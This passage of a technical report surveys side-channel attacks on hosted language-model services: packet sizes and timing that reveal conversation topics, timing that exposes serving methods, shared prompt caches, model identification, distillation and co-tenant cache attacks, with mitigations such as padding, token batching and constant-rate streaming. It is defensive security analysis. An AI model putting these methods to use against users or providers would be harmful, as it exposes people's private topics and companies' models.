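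*KeyPooling* (2026) examines the same weakness in other relay services. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) recommends a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another, set by whichever part of the service can identify the groups. For OpenRouter's customers, only OpenRouter can do that. Even if a provider's hardware separated its tenants perfectly, it would not separate these customers from one another, because their requests all arrive under one account.

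### What encrypted traffic gives away

A network observer can see the size and time of each encrypted packet, but can't read the replies or send requests in a user's name. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Common encryption adds a fixed amount to a message's length, so longer text makes a longer packet. *From Models to Services* describes a 2024 attack by Weiss and colleagues that used these lengths to reconstruct 29% of commercial assistants' responses and infer the topic of 55%.

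Timing can leak information even if all packets are the same size. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Predictable text arrives faster because the large model accepts more of the drafted tokens. If drafting four tokens takes 20 milliseconds and checking them takes 40, the user gets four tokens in 60 milliseconds when the large model accepts them all, but only one corrected token when it rejects the first.

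Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, showed that response times reveal something about how a company serves its model. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took equally long on easy and hard requests, while the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy ones. An ordinary customer could therefore tell that OpenAI had adopted some method that speeds up easy requests, though not which one.

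For users, the main risk is that an observer learns what they are discussing. On the ChatGPT website, the researchers could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time after one message, compared with 50% for guessing. With GPT-4, they could tell which of ten languages an answer was written in 49% of the time. These tests used packet sizes as well as timing.

The attack on GPT-3.5 needed recent training data. Timings that the researchers collected on the first day were useless after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. The timings for Claude stayed useful throughout the month.

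In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to pick out conversations on one sensitive topic from the sizes and timing of packets. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that reaches 100% if the classifier ranks every conversation on the topic above all the others.

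McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an observer could find at least 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. Their sample is too small to establish this. Even if none of the 11,716 ordinary questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be about one in 3,900. At that rate, there would be two or three false alarms for each target conversation, and the observer would still miss most of the target conversations. The researchers advise reading the projection conservatively.

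### Padding, batching and a constant rate

McDonald and Bar Or collected their main results before OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to fix it or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer, which hides the length of the tokens but not their timing. This padding lowered the classifier's score for one Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not practical with current methods, but a drop of under five points is a modest margin if the methods improve.

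Sending several tokens at once worked better for most models. For the models tested, groups of five or more tokens removed most of the risk, although one OpenAI model remained at 94.8%. Mixing in fake packets gave moderate protection but doubled or tripled the traffic.

Carlini and Nasr suggest sending one token at fixed intervals, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. The fixed memory turns in Lau and colleagues' processor follow the same idea. At one token every 80 milliseconds, this would add less than 10% to the traffic and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. An observer could no longer see the model's speed, but could still see the answer's length unless the empty messages continued after the answer ended.

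The newest large test suggests that traffic can also identify the model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten public models. A classifier correctly identified the model 97.7% of the time and the kind of request, out of six, 76.7% of the time. It also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy.

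The researchers ran the models on their own server and gave the classifier examples from every model it had to recognise. A commercial service uses different hardware and handles many users at once, so an observer would need fresh examples from that service. The traffic they tested also lacked the kind of padding that some companies now add.

### Compared with sharing the victim's machine

The next table sets these attacks beside two kinds of co-tenant attack.

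| Attack | Access needed | Cost | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | A customer account | $4 to $12 for a small model | One layer's weights, in disguised coordinates |
| Distillation | Accounts, or a reseller | The price of the answers, plus training | An imitation of selected skills |
| Prompt-cache timing | An account that shares a cache with the victim | Up to $8.44 for an audit test | Whether someone had sent a given text, and one model's type |
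| Encrypted traffic | A place on the user's network path | Sample requests for training | The topic, the language or the model's name |
| Processor cache | A program on the victim's machine | About $25 to get onto a Cloud Run machine, and $2,300 to train 16 candidates for VGG-16 | Sizes of most layers, in the laboratory |
| Neighbouring GPU instance | Part of the victim's GPU | Rent for an instance | The model's name from a list, and the length of answers |

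Someone observing the network learns much the same things as another user of the same GPU, so anyone who pays for an unshared GPU to hide that information should also check what the network traffic reveals.

Attacks on processor caches still reveal the most about a model's architecture, but distillation is more useful than a list of layer sizes to a company that wants a rival product. Distillation also works on models that run on separate GPUs, where the attack that counts matrix tiles in the processor's cache fails.

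A client is at a disadvantage because every request passes through the provider's system. A large distillation campaign leaves records of accounts, payments and prompts, and the NSA, CISA and FBI want companies to pool these records because the requests may be spread over several services. A co-tenant that times its own memory accesses leaves almost no such records, and a network observer who only listens leaves no trace at the provider.
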